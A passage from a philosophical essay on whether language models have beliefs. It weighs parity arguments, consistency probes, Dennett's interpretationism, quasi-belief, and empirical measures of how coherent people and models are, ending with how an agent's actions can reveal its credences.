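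Close similarity isn't always necessary either. As Dennett points out, people design better traps by thinking about what an animal knows, prefers and wants to avoid, although they share much less with the animal than with one another. The evidence from likeness comes in degrees. A critic therefore has good reason to say that the presumption of rationality is better supported for people than for models, but not that it is unnecessary for people.

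### Objecting only to coherence alone

A critic can instead narrow premise 3. On the narrower version, if the *only* evidence for an ascription is its coherence, and a rival is equally coherent, nobody has identified the belief. This doesn't undermine ascribing beliefs to people, because nobody does that on the basis of coherence alone. Tala says "Oru" when it rains, so her interpreter rejects the reading on which she takes rain for sunshine. Someone using a CCS probe has no such evidence for rejecting the rival reading on which the probe tracks popular opinion.

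This is the best way to resist the argument, because it exposes an ambiguity in "fits the evidence". Premise 2 is clearly true if a rival only has to be coherent and match a person's choices. But premise 3 threatens premise 5 only if the rivals also fit all the other evidence an interpreter can use. Few of the wild rivals do, and most of the rivals that remain differ only slightly from the ordinary reading, as with Karl's credence in the trader's visit. With the narrower premise 3, step 4 no longer follows.

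The narrower premise weakens the critic's case because it gives no reason to reject a method that combines coherence with other evidence, even if the method reads the model's activations. It is an objection only to relying on a single kind of evidence, and someone who makes the parity reply can accept it. Herrmann and Levinstein in effect already do, since coherence is only one of their four requirements and further evidence could show that the others are met.

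In the bubble case, even all of Karl's behaviour isn't enough to settle what he believes, so the interpreter has to presume that his beliefs are reasonable. A defender of probes might also argue that we can presume the same about a model. Its training text includes a good deal of zoology, so "bats can see" is more reasonable for it to believe than "bats are blind". That favours a feature that marks the first sentence as true over one that tracks popular opinion.

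A presumption of reasonableness helps only against unreasonable rivals. Suppose the model also has a feature that tracks what zoologists would say. The views it tracks are at least as reasonable as the model's own beliefs, and more reasonable if the model has some eccentric view about bats. In that case, the presumption would lead a researcher to pick the wrong feature. Karl's neighbours could make a similar mistake. If he knows what the village doctor thinks about mushrooms but disagrees with her, neighbours who ascribe only reasonable opinions to him might credit him with hers. They can find out which opinion is his by seeing which one he acts on. A researcher would need comparable evidence about which feature the model relies on.

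### Accepting indeterminacy

Someone who finds premises 1 to 3 convincing could accept step 4 and give up premise 5. They would then hold that nobody identifies what anyone else believes, either because there is no fact to identify or because talk of belief is only a useful device. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a fictionalist version of the second option for language models, on which pretending that they have attitudes makes conversation easier but doesn't commit anyone to the attitudes' existence. A thorough sceptic could take the same position about people.

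Dennett accepted some indeterminacy without going that far. A man in a bar once phoned a biologist Dennett knew to settle a bet, and asked whether rabbits were birds. When the biologist said they weren't, the man said "Damn!" and hung up. Most people would need a lot of explanation to be persuaded that he really believed rabbits are birds. When people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, the intentional strategy gives no clear answer, and Dennett thought that in such cases there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. But he held that when and why this happens is an objective matter. He also thought the possibility of two radically different interpretations of a human being that are equally good was negligible in practice.

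Dennett also argued that belief ascriptions are more than a convenience. In his example, Martians who can predict all human behaviour from physics watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They predict each movement of his fingers and vibration of his vocal cords. But unless they also see him as having beliefs and desires, Dennett said, they will miss that countless other movements and sounds would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. This pattern exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions.

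*Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), a response to an early version of Dennett's paper, offers a related defence. It argues that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that critics unfairly reject them by demanding a test that would settle whether they apply in every possible state of the world. On this view, the bubble reading may show that the concept of belief has limits, but not that Karl's neighbours are wrong about his sister.

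Accepting step 4 does little to help a critic of probes. If nobody's beliefs are determinate, then a probe that finds no determinate beliefs in a model hasn't failed at something people manage with one another. The critic has kept premise 3 by conceding parity. Usefulness would still distinguish good probes from bad ones. A probe that detects the word "not" doesn't help predict what a model will say about bats. A probe for popular opinion may predict how the model completes a proverb but not what it advises a zookeeper. A researcher would again have to look beyond coherence to find out how useful a probe is.

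### Whether charity makes an ascription true

Interpretationists and representationalists disagree about what an ascription has to get right, so they judge premise 3 differently. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, state interpretationism as a test: a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They judge an explanation by how accurate its predictions are, how wide a range of circumstances they cover, and how easy they are to derive. The explanation that a woman buys coffee because she wants some does well on all three. It suggests, for instance, that she won't want more after several cups but may want some tomorrow. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground adds nothing, since we can't independently tell when it wants to.

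They apply the same test to a language model that has read that Lu is a professor of French history. When asked about Lu, the model may say that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. In principle, the model's training and weights explain these answers, but it is much easier to predict them by supposing that the model believes Lu is a French history professor and has general beliefs about such people. If its answers about Lu were radically inconsistent, that explanation would fail, and an interpretationist would no longer attribute those beliefs to the model.

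For an interpretationist, charity is part of what makes an ascription true, and there is no further fact about the subject's beliefs that the best interpretation could miss. Premise 3 is therefore false, as the parity reply requires, wherever one interpretation is clearly best, even if worse ones are also coherent. Where two interpretations are equally good, the subject's beliefs are indeterminate to the extent that the two differ.

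As Lederman and Mahowald emphasize, interpretationism doesn't require a belief to have any particular internal correlate. It therefore supports ascribing beliefs to models much more directly than it supports reading those beliefs from their activations, and it isn't a defence of CCS.

For a representationalist, charity and coherence are only evidence about an inner state, and the best interpretation could be wrong about it. Premise 3 then resembles an ordinary rule of evidence, that an observation can't decide between two hypotheses that both predict it. Suppose a researcher gives a credence of 1/3 to each of three hypotheses about a feature: that it is the model's belief, that it tracks popular opinion, and that it detects the word "not". She finds that the feature gives opposite verdicts on "Bats can see" and "Bats are blind". A detector for "not" would treat the two alike, so her credence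 in that hypothesis drops to nearly 0 and her credence in each of the others rises to about 1/2. Further coherence tests that belief and popular opinion would both pass don't change these credences.

On this view, a person's coherence is also only evidence about their inner states, and Karl's neighbours need other evidence to tell his beliefs from the doctor's. The parity reply then demands only equal standards, and representationalists have some idea of what those are. According to Millière and Buckner, theories of representation now largely agree that an internal state has to carry information about what it represents and that the system has to use that information. It must also be possible for the state to be wrong.

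Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, discuss an experiment in which researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in Othello, without describing the rules or the board. The researchers then trained probes to tell from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. This accuracy alone doesn't show that the model used the information, since some critics of probing object that correlations are easy to find. Chalmers describes a further test, in which researchers changed the activations so that a square read as white instead of black, and the model chose moves that suited the altered board. The Othello probes learned from labels, so their success doesn't show that a search for coherence could have found the same features. But the intervention provides the kind of evidence that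 can distinguish a feature the model uses from one it doesn't.

Goldstein and Levinstein think a representationalist will find it easier than an interpretationist to settle whether models have beliefs, because we have much less behavioural evidence about models than about people but can inspect models' internal states. Since the two cases therefore rest on different kinds of evidence, parity means at most that each body of evidence must rule out the rival hypotheses that matter.

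### Quasi-belief

Much research on models can proceed without agreement between the two camps. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, introduces the term "quasi-belief" for this purpose. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for the new term, so saying that a model has a quasi-belief leaves open whether it has a belief.

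Suppose a model planning a trip says that a museum opens at ten and therefore suggests a later train. A user can say that the model quasi-believes the museum opens at ten, and use this to predict that it will also advise against breakfast at half past ten. An interpretationist will add that this is a belief, and a representationalist will ask about the model's inner states, but both can accept the prediction. Chalmers suspects that some of their disagreement is verbal, because there are several related notions of belief and the word doesn't clearly pick out one of them.

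Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that one could also say ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, quasi-desires to know more about the person typing. To him, the difference between ELIZA and a modern model seems to be more than one of degree. He also thinks philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald offer an answer to the first objection. They argue that ELIZA's behaviour is better explained by treating it as a lookup table, which also predicts its characteristic mistakes. The second objection is fair, but it isn't a reason to avoid the term "quasi-belief" in the meantime.

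The notion of quasi-belief sets aside the dispute about what belief is, but it leaves the problem of rival interpretations. A model's quasi-beliefs depend on which schemes of interpretation count as appropriate, and if several do, they may ascribe different quasi-beliefs to the same model. Quasi-beliefs also depend on behaviour, so a feature doesn't qualify just because it is coherent. A researcher who claimed to have found a quasi-belief with a probe would have to show that the probe's output predicts what the model does.

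### Ascribing mentality by default

Grzankowski and colleagues place the burden of proof on the skeptic. They conclude that when a system seems coherent, knowledgeable and engaged in conversation, people should treat it as having a mind unless they find a specific reason not to, called a defeater. They quote a thought experiment from Stevan Harnad about someone who has corresponded with a pen-pal for a lifetime. That person would never need to see the pen-pal to infer that he had a mind, so if a machine could correspond in the same way, it would be arbitrary to deny it a mind just because it is a machine. Grzankowski and colleagues mention radical interpretation, citing Lewis and Davidson, as one way to justify inferring a mind from appearances.

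They consider two kinds of proposed defeater: that a model's abilities fail under small changes to a task, and that its training or mechanism explains its behaviour without mental states. They answer the second with their own parity argument. Someone who says that a model has no beliefs because it only multiplies matrices must either accept that neurophysiology would rule out beliefs in people, or explain why mechanistic and mental explanations compete in models but not in people. A critic can take the second option, just as a critic of the parity reply can point to evidence that people have about each other but lack about models.

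They call their view modest inflationism. It allows people to ascribe states such as belief and desire to models, since some plausible theories hold that these require little more than an inner state with the right content and causal role, but it calls for much more caution about consciousness. They leave open whether any of those theories gives a complete account of human belief. If a model meets the conditions of one, they say, it has a real mental state of a less demanding kind, even if human beliefs involve more.

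A default in favour of the claim that a chatbot has beliefs doesn't extend to the claim that a particular feature found by a probe is one of them. The pen-pal's letters are evidence about the pen-pal as a whole, and nothing comparable is available for a single feature. A CCS reading also faces a defeater from the start, because the probe may have found a rival feature, such as popular opinion. A researcher would have to address that possibility before treating the feature as a belief.

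### Thermostats and lecterns

If interpreters may presume rationality and then count whatever fits as a belief, it seems that almost anything could have beliefs. A thermostat could be said to believe that the room is too cold when it turns on the boiler, and its beliefs would be perfectly coherent. Suppose a closed switch counts as an output of 1 for "The room is too cold" and 0 for its negation, and an open switch counts as the reverse. The two outputs always sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the CCS loss is exactly 0. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, complains more generally that interpretationism ascribes mental states to artificial systems too readily.

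Dennett raised the problem himself, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. The lectern could be interpreted as believing that it is at the centre of the civilized world and wanting above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. Dennett replied that this interpretation gives us no predictive power we didn't already have, because everyone knew the lectern would stay put and he had chosen its beliefs and desires to match.

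The thermostat is harder to dismiss. Dennett was willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, but he pointed out that they have little content. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment. Nothing in its internal organization makes its states about temperature, so at most it believes that some A is too F.

Suppose engineers improve the device. They give it an eye that recognizes shivering people, an ear so people can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. They also let it choose its own fuel and buy it from the cheapest dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that would suit the device and fewer interpretations of its states that make sense of how it works. Eventually only one interpretation is left in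 practice, and at that point Dennett was prepared to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this room.

His answer implies that a thermostat differs from a person only in degree, and a representationalist may well want a sharper line. But it also explains why a thermostat's perfect coherence counts for so little. The states of a two-state system can be coherently interpreted as being about rooms, tanks or trains. As a system's states become more richly connected with one another and with the world, there are fewer ways to interpret them, and coherence between a sentence and its negation is only a small part of that connection. A language model has far more internal structure than a thermostat, though how well its states connect with anything outside text is a separate question.

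The parity argument concludes only that the existence of coherent rivals is a bad reason for saying that nobody could ever identify a model's beliefs. It doesn't infer belief from coherence, so the thermostat isn't a problem for it. Premise 5 assumes that people have beliefs to identify. Showing that a model has beliefs would require a version of premise 5 for models, which is what is in dispute. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly reject an objection to model beliefs without concluding that models have them. They reply to the claim that a system trained on patterns in text can't understand anything by noting that human thought also involves a great deal of pattern recognition, so the objection would count against people too. But they still find the evidence that models have beliefs and desires inconclusive.

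## Incoherent people and incoherent models

People contradict themselves, misjudge probabilities, and change their answers when someone rewords a question. Lewis allowed for this by requiring a person's states to conform only more or less to the common-sense theory of persons. He didn't say how far those states could depart from the theory and still count as beliefs. Critics often cite the inconsistency of language models as a reason to deny that they have beliefs, so the parity reply depends partly on whether people are any more consistent.

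### The errors people make

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment about a fictional woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable than the first, but 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people judging by resemblance, since Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller.

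Psychologists don't conclude that the students had no beliefs about Linda. To say that the students made a mistake, a psychologist has to assume that they understood the description and meant by "and" what other people mean by it. A more charitable interpreter might say the students made no mistake because they took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. But according to *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026), the error persists when experimenters change the task to prevent such misreadings.

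People also avoid the error in some circumstances. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, participants guessed the results of a health survey. When asked for percentages, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When asked for the number of men out of 100, only 25% did. The participants could evidently follow the rule, but the form of the question affected whether they applied it.

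Tversky and Kahneman had published a similar result about choices in 1981. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. They told a group of 152 people that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first. They told another group of 155 that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second carried a one in three chance that nobody would die and a two in three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first, though the programmes were the same. Nobody answered both versions, so the experiment didn't show that any particular person was inconsistent. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the people in them would have chosen differently under the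 other description.

### One measure for people and models

A simple measure of incoherence is |P(A) + P(not-A) − 1|. It is 0 when someone's credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1, as they should. Imannezhad and colleagues applied it to 553 Americans who had judged, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden were to win various states. Ignoring other candidates, someone who gave Trump a 70% chance of winning Ohio and Biden a 55% chance would score |0.70 + 0.55 − 1| = 0.25. The participants' average was 0.248, even though they answered both questions in the same block.

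Imannezhad and colleagues then put the same questions to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They ran it once for each participant, giving it that person's age, gender, education and home state and asking for first impressions. Its average was 0.00004. It also rated a combination of two results as likelier than one of them in 18.8% of cases, compared with 58.5% for the people. GPT-5 could have achieved that low average by subtracting Trump's chance from 100 to get Biden's, because it had access to its last seven answers and the six questions about single states came first. The people could also have subtracted, but most of the time they didn't.

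In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested two other models without letting them see their earlier answers. Each question concerned a short text and three labels, exactly one of which applied, and they asked separately whether a label applied and whether it didn't. One model was Qwen3.8-27B, whose weights are public, which they ran with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. They obtained its probabilities both by asking it to state them and by measuring the probability it assigned to "yes" as the first token of its answer. The other was Jev, a commercial system that outputs a probability instead of text.

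| Subject | Source of the probabilities | Average of \|P(A) + P(not-A) − 1\| |
|---|---|---|
| 553 people | Ratings from 0 to 100 | 0.248 |
| GPT-5 | Ratings from 0 to 100 | 0.00004 |
| Jev | Direct output | 0.064 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Stated probabilities | 0.122 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | First token | 0.293 |

Only the first two rows use the same questions, so small differences between the others and the human figure mean little. Still, the people were roughly as incoherent as the worst of the model readings. A critic who denied that Qwen has beliefs because of this number alone would have trouble explaining why the participants have any. A low number doesn't show that a system has beliefs either. As Li and colleagues point out, a system that gave every label a probability of 1/3 and every negated label 2/3 would pass all their checks, though its probabilities would carry no information about the text.

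The human figure also raises a problem for Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). The first term of its loss is the square of this measure. For the person who gave Trump 0.70 and Biden 0.55, the first term is 0.0625 and the second is 0.55², or about 0.30, so the loss is about 0.365. A probe that output 0.5 for everything would have a loss of 0.25, so CCS would select that uninformative probe over one that matched this person's credences. If a model's beliefs are as incoherent as a typical person's, a search for near-perfect coherence may miss them.

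### Fragmentation

Philosophers can explain some inconsistent beliefs by dividing them into fragments. In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), Lewis recalled that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. He explained that his beliefs were divided into fragments that guided him in different situations. Each fragment was consistent, so an interpreter could make sense of what he did in any one situation by ascribing to him the beliefs active in it.

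The same idea can explain incoherent credences. Perhaps the person judging Ohio thinks of Trump's rallies when asked about Trump, and has credence 0.70 that he will win and 0.30 that he will lose. When asked about Biden, she thinks of his lead in the polls, and has credence 0.55 that he will win and 0.45 that he will lose. Each pair is coherent, but a researcher who adds her credence in a Trump win from the first pair to her credence in a Biden win from the second gets 1.25.

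An interpreter who could invent a new fragment for each answer could excuse any inconsistency. Fragmentation explains an inconsistency only when there are few fragments and the interpreter can say in advance what will trigger each one. Lewis's beliefs meet this condition, because questions about the street and questions about the railway would have drawn on different parts of his mental map. He also put the fragments together once he noticed the conflict, and gave up the belief about the street.

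A language model's separate conversations are an obvious place to look for fragments, because the model normally has no access in one conversation to its answers in another. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as a share's return the next day falling in a certain range. When they asked about each event in a separate session, the answers were often incoherent. When they put all 14 questions to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at once, the incoherence almost disappeared. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, also treat coherence within one conversation as a weaker achievement than coherence across several.

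### More demanding tests of models

Recent models mostly give coherent answers about a claim and its negation, even when asked in separate conversations. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found this for seven models and then ran a harder test. Suppose a model reads a news source's past reports and has a credence of 0.7 that the source is careful. It also thinks that a new report is true with probability 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. Its credence in the report should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. If the model says 0.6 when asked about the report directly, its answers are incoherent, although no two of them contradict each other.

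The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Other models did worse, and Potash asked some questions in three different wordings to find out why. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, equivalent to 6 or 7 points for probabilities near 50%. When the wording changed, GLM's gaps varied in both directions and largely cancelled out, but many of Gemini's remained. GLM therefore resembles someone with a reasonably coherent opinion who reports it unreliably. Some psychologists explain human errors the same way, as noise in how people report underlying coherent probabilities. That explanation doesn't fit Gemini, because its judgments themselves conflict.

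Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. In one case, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return in one range, 0.3833 to a return in the next range, and 0.8167 to a return in either. The last figure should have been the sum of the first two, 0.7833. A gambler who bought the first two bets and sold the third would gain about 0.033 whatever happened, or 0.011 per unit staked. Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199, although the models were about equally accurate. Random variation explains little of the incoherence that remains in GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, since 95% of its answers were identical in five runs.

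Andrews and Sarkar found that that model's answers became significantly less coherent when the user added a remark that had nothing to do with the forecast, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" or a mention of having had coffee. Something similar happens to people, even though it seems a strange way for a believer to behave. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' member countries were African. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65.

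Rewording a plain factual question can also change a model's answer. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing the questions on a test of common misconceptions lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy only from 76.3% to 73.7%. Such an average can hide larger changes, because answers that become wrong are offset by others that become right, so the study also uses a stricter standard that requires a correct answer under every paraphrase. Most of the models in the study are old, and models are generally becoming more consistent. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 sometimes did worse than people on probability problems, and *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models break the rules of logic and probability less often than smaller ones.

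### The robustness argument

Suppose a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would start to suspect that she had memorized the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues set out the corresponding argument about language models:

1. A model that has a capacity should succeed at every kind of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails at a task of this kind.
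3. So we should be less confident that it has the capacity, because the capacity no longer best explains the model's successes.

Applied to belief, the argument would be that a model that believes bats can see should say so however the question is worded. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that evidence of this kind can count against a capacity, but they give several reasons for caution, one of which is that performance can fail to reveal competence. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. It could then fail even if it can count, as a person with poor eyesight might.

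Their next reason is that people make similar mistakes. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Models have made this kind of error with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the user had changed the riddle so that the mother died instead. In both cases, a familiar question seems to trigger a familiar answer before the details are checked. Nobody concludes from the Moses error that people can't reason or don't know who built the Ark.

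Grzankowski and colleagues also note that the argument depends on how narrowly one defines the capacity. People usually feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against their beliefs. If belief included this discomfort, a model that lacked it would have no beliefs, however consistent its answers were. If belief required only making simple assertions or choices that suit the situation, a chess program might have beliefs. They allow that, on any reasonable definition of a capacity, a catastrophic pattern of errors would be strong evidence against it.

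The appeal to competence works best when someone can identify what interfered with performance. In the "strawberry" case, the explanation also predicts that the model will do better if the user types the letters with spaces between them. It is harder to say why a phone battery should interfere with a forecast. Without such an explanation, a defender could blame any failure on performance, and no behaviour would count against the claim that a model believes something.

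Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of unreliability. If a model consistently gives the same wrong answer to a question, this suggests that it has a false belief. If its answer depends on the prompt, it seems to make different judgments at different times and to have no stable belief on the matter. He compares the second case with what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, in which a person has no definite belief but may have one relative to a context. For example, a model that answers that bats are blind however the question is worded seems to have a false belief about bats, while one that gives this answer only when the user has just mentioned a proverb may have no settled belief. If the answer always changes in response to the same kind of cue, this could also be a case of fragmentation.

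Stable answers don't always show a stable belief. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a guessing game in which a model secretly chooses an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. A model that started with a whale could truthfully say that its object is a mammal and lives in the sea, then switch to a dolphin without contradicting itself. A better test is to also ask about related matters, as *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) does to distinguish structured from unstructured beliefs. If a model believes that bats can see, it should also be able to answer questions about their eyes sensibly.

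### Whether a model ought to be coherent

The comparison so far assumes that incoherence is a fault in a model, as it is in a person. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that this is true of only some models. They distinguish the irrational from the arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she falls short of a standard that applies to her, while a toaster is arational because no such standard applies to it.

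Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that a belief is defective if it is false. Someone who falsely believes that she is the head chef of a French restaurant is mistaken, whereas someone who only imagines it is not. Developers first train a language model only to predict text, so an internal state that helps with prediction isn't defective, even if it represents the world falsely. The text contains many contradictions, and a model may predict it well by giving a high probability to both a claim and its negation. They conclude that a model with only this training doesn't generally have beliefs and has no obligation to be coherent.

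Further training can change this if it rewards truthful answers. The model's internal states are then supposed to be true as well as useful for prediction, and contradictory states can't all be true. For credences, Hofweber and colleagues rely on a theorem that James Joyce proved in 1998. It uses a score for how far credences are from the truth, which counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, squares each credence's distance from that value, and adds up the results. If someone has a credence of 0.70 that Trump will win Ohio and 0.55 that Biden will, the score is 0.3² + 0.55², or about 0.39, if Trump wins, and 0.7² + 0.45², or about 0.69, if Biden wins. The coherent credences 0.575 and 0.425 score about 0.36 and 0.66, so they are closer to the truth in both cases. Joyce showed that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are closer to the truth whatever happens, so anyone who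 aims at the truth has a reason to be coherent.

The argument assumes that a state's function determines whether it is a belief. An interpretationist could reject this and say that a model trained only on prediction has beliefs if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. The contrast with people is also less sharp than it seems. Hofweber and colleagues say that people learn from a world without contradictions, but people also learn a great deal from other people, who often contradict themselves. Hofweber and colleagues also admit that human raters may reward what the raters believe, which isn't always true.

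Even if a model should be coherent, its contradictions can be hard to interpret. A model tuned for truthfulness has usually learned from contradictory text first. When it contradicts itself, it may be failing to aim at the truth or succeeding in imitating its training text. Hofweber and colleagues propose to separate these explanations by training new models on text with a known amount of contradiction. In their early results, the models' probabilities reflected how much contradiction the text contained. They take this largely to favour the view that rational norms affect models, but a model that only imitated its training text would show the same pattern.

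### Pattern and self-correction

The amount of incoherence gives no general reason to ascribe beliefs to people but not to models. On the simplest measure, the best models are far more coherent than people. The kinds of error that people and models make are more informative. People's mistakes, for example, are evidence of their other beliefs. A psychologist who knows that people judge by resemblance can predict which statements about Linda will mislead them, and the prediction depends on what they think feminists and bank tellers are like.

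Some mistakes by models are not like this. When Li and colleagues used first-token probabilities, Qwen answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When they asked it to state its probabilities, it answered "no" to both in only 10 pairs and "yes" to both in 47. No belief about the texts explains this reversal, so at least part of the incoherence must come from the way the researchers obtained the probabilities. Different models can also err in opposite directions. When Potash asked about claims with several parts, Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to give the whole claim a higher probability than its answers about the parts implied, whereas Gemini tended to give it a lower one. To allow for a model's errors, an interpreter has to learn how that particular model goes wrong, and can't rely on experience with people or even other models.

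People are also better able to correct themselves permanently, though they don't always do so. When Tversky and Kahneman showed students the correct argument about Linda beside an argument from resemblance, 65% found the one from resemblance more convincing. But someone who sees a mistake, as Lewis did about Nassau Street, can remember the correction the next day. GPT-OSS-120B gave coherent answers when it saw all 14 questions together, which shows that it could take account of how they were related. Andrews and Sarkar didn't test whether it could repair a conflict between answers it had already given. Even if it could, a correction in one conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so the next conversation starts without it unless the system stores a record.

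An interpreter therefore often has better grounds for ascribing a belief to a model in a particular conversation than for ascribing it to the model in general. To justify the general ascription, the model must give the same answer in separate conversations, when the question is reworded, and after irrelevant remarks. Many of a leading model's answers to ordinary factual questions probably meet this standard, but its forecasts and its opinions on disputed subjects are less likely to.

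## Actions and preferences as evidence of belief

People show what they believe through their actions as well as their answers to questions. Someone who says the ice is safe but walks around the pond probably doesn't believe it. Lewis's rationalization principle uses this kind of evidence, because it requires the ascribed beliefs and desires to give the subject good reasons for what it does. To apply the principle to a language model, an interpreter has to know what the model does and what desires, if any, it has.

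### Bets and scoring rules

Karl's choice between two bets on the weather showed which outcome he thought more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein mention this method along with another, the scoring rule, which pays people according to the credences they report and can give them a reason to report honestly. Under the Brier rule, someone who reports a credence of x in rain receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it stays dry. Suppose Nadia's credence in rain is 0.7. These are her prospects for four possible reports:

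| Report | Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

She does best by reporting 0.7, which gives her 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. In general, someone with credence p who reports x can expect

$$1 - p(1-p) - (x-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when x equals p. A rule that always makes the honest report the best one is called strictly proper. A more obvious rule, which pays x dollars for rain and 1 − x dollars for dry weather, isn't proper. Under that rule Nadia could expect $0.58 from reporting 0.7 but $0.70 from reporting 1, so she would do better to exaggerate.

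The Brier rule reveals Nadia's credence only if she wants the money, trusts the experimenter to pay and values every extra cent equally. If she values a payment in proportion to its square root, her best report is about 0.65, and an experimenter who didn't know how she values money would underestimate her confidence. Inferring belief from bets or scoring rules therefore requires an assumption about desire. An interpreter who can't make that assumption has to work out belief and desire together, which is the aim of representation theorems.

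### From chatbots to agents

Herrmann and Levinstein argued that these methods fail for language models. A user can promise a model a dollar, but the model can't receive it, and it might not care about money even if it had a bank account. Writing in 2024, they added that models do no long-term planning, have no bodies and simply output probabilities for tokens, so an observer has little behaviour to interpret. They concluded that researchers should look for a model's beliefs in its internal states.

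The point about payment depends less on money than it seems to. A scoring rule works with anything the subject wants more of. A user can tell a model to maximize its expected Brier score, and if the model adopts this goal and can do the arithmetic, it has the same reason to report its credence as Nadia. The difficulty is knowing whether it has adopted the goal. (Developers could also use the Brier score as a reward in training, but that would change the model instead of paying the one whose beliefs they wanted to measure.)

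The point about limited behaviour is weaker now that developers build agents, systems that run a model repeatedly, carry out the commands it writes and feed the results back to it. The model still only outputs text, but through these commands it can edit files, run programs and search the web. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the AI evaluation organization METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and development, and that the models' abilities are becoming harder to measure.

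Levinstein takes account of this change in later work with Goldstein, where they call coding agents "striking new evidence" on whether models have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. These agents divide an objective into smaller ones, write and test code in several files, and change their plans when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that text was never too narrow a medium for action, since much human action now takes place in text and a person who could act only by typing could still have beliefs and desires.

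Suppose a user asks an agent to make a slow website faster. The agent measures the loading time, compresses the images and measures again. The time hasn't changed, so it examines the database. The natural explanation is that it thought the images were the cause and found out that they weren't. Tala changed her mind in the same way when she saw the sprinkler and put back her umbrella. If the user had only asked why the site was slow, the agent might have repeated what people usually say about slow websites. It is harder to explain a long series of steps this way when each one depends on the results of the last.

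An interpreter can also learn what an agent believes from what it doesn't check. Suppose that before compressing the images, the agent could check that someone has backed them up. The check takes one step, and a missing backup would take ten steps to put right later. If the agent's credence that there is no backup is above 0.1, skipping the check would add more than one step on average, so an agent that wants to finish quickly should check. If such an agent skips the check, the interpreter can treat the choice as a bet, without having to pay the agent, and infer that its credence in a backup is at least 0.9.

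Researchers can also save a run partway through, change one piece of evidence (such as a log entry that mentions the backup), and see what the agent does instead.

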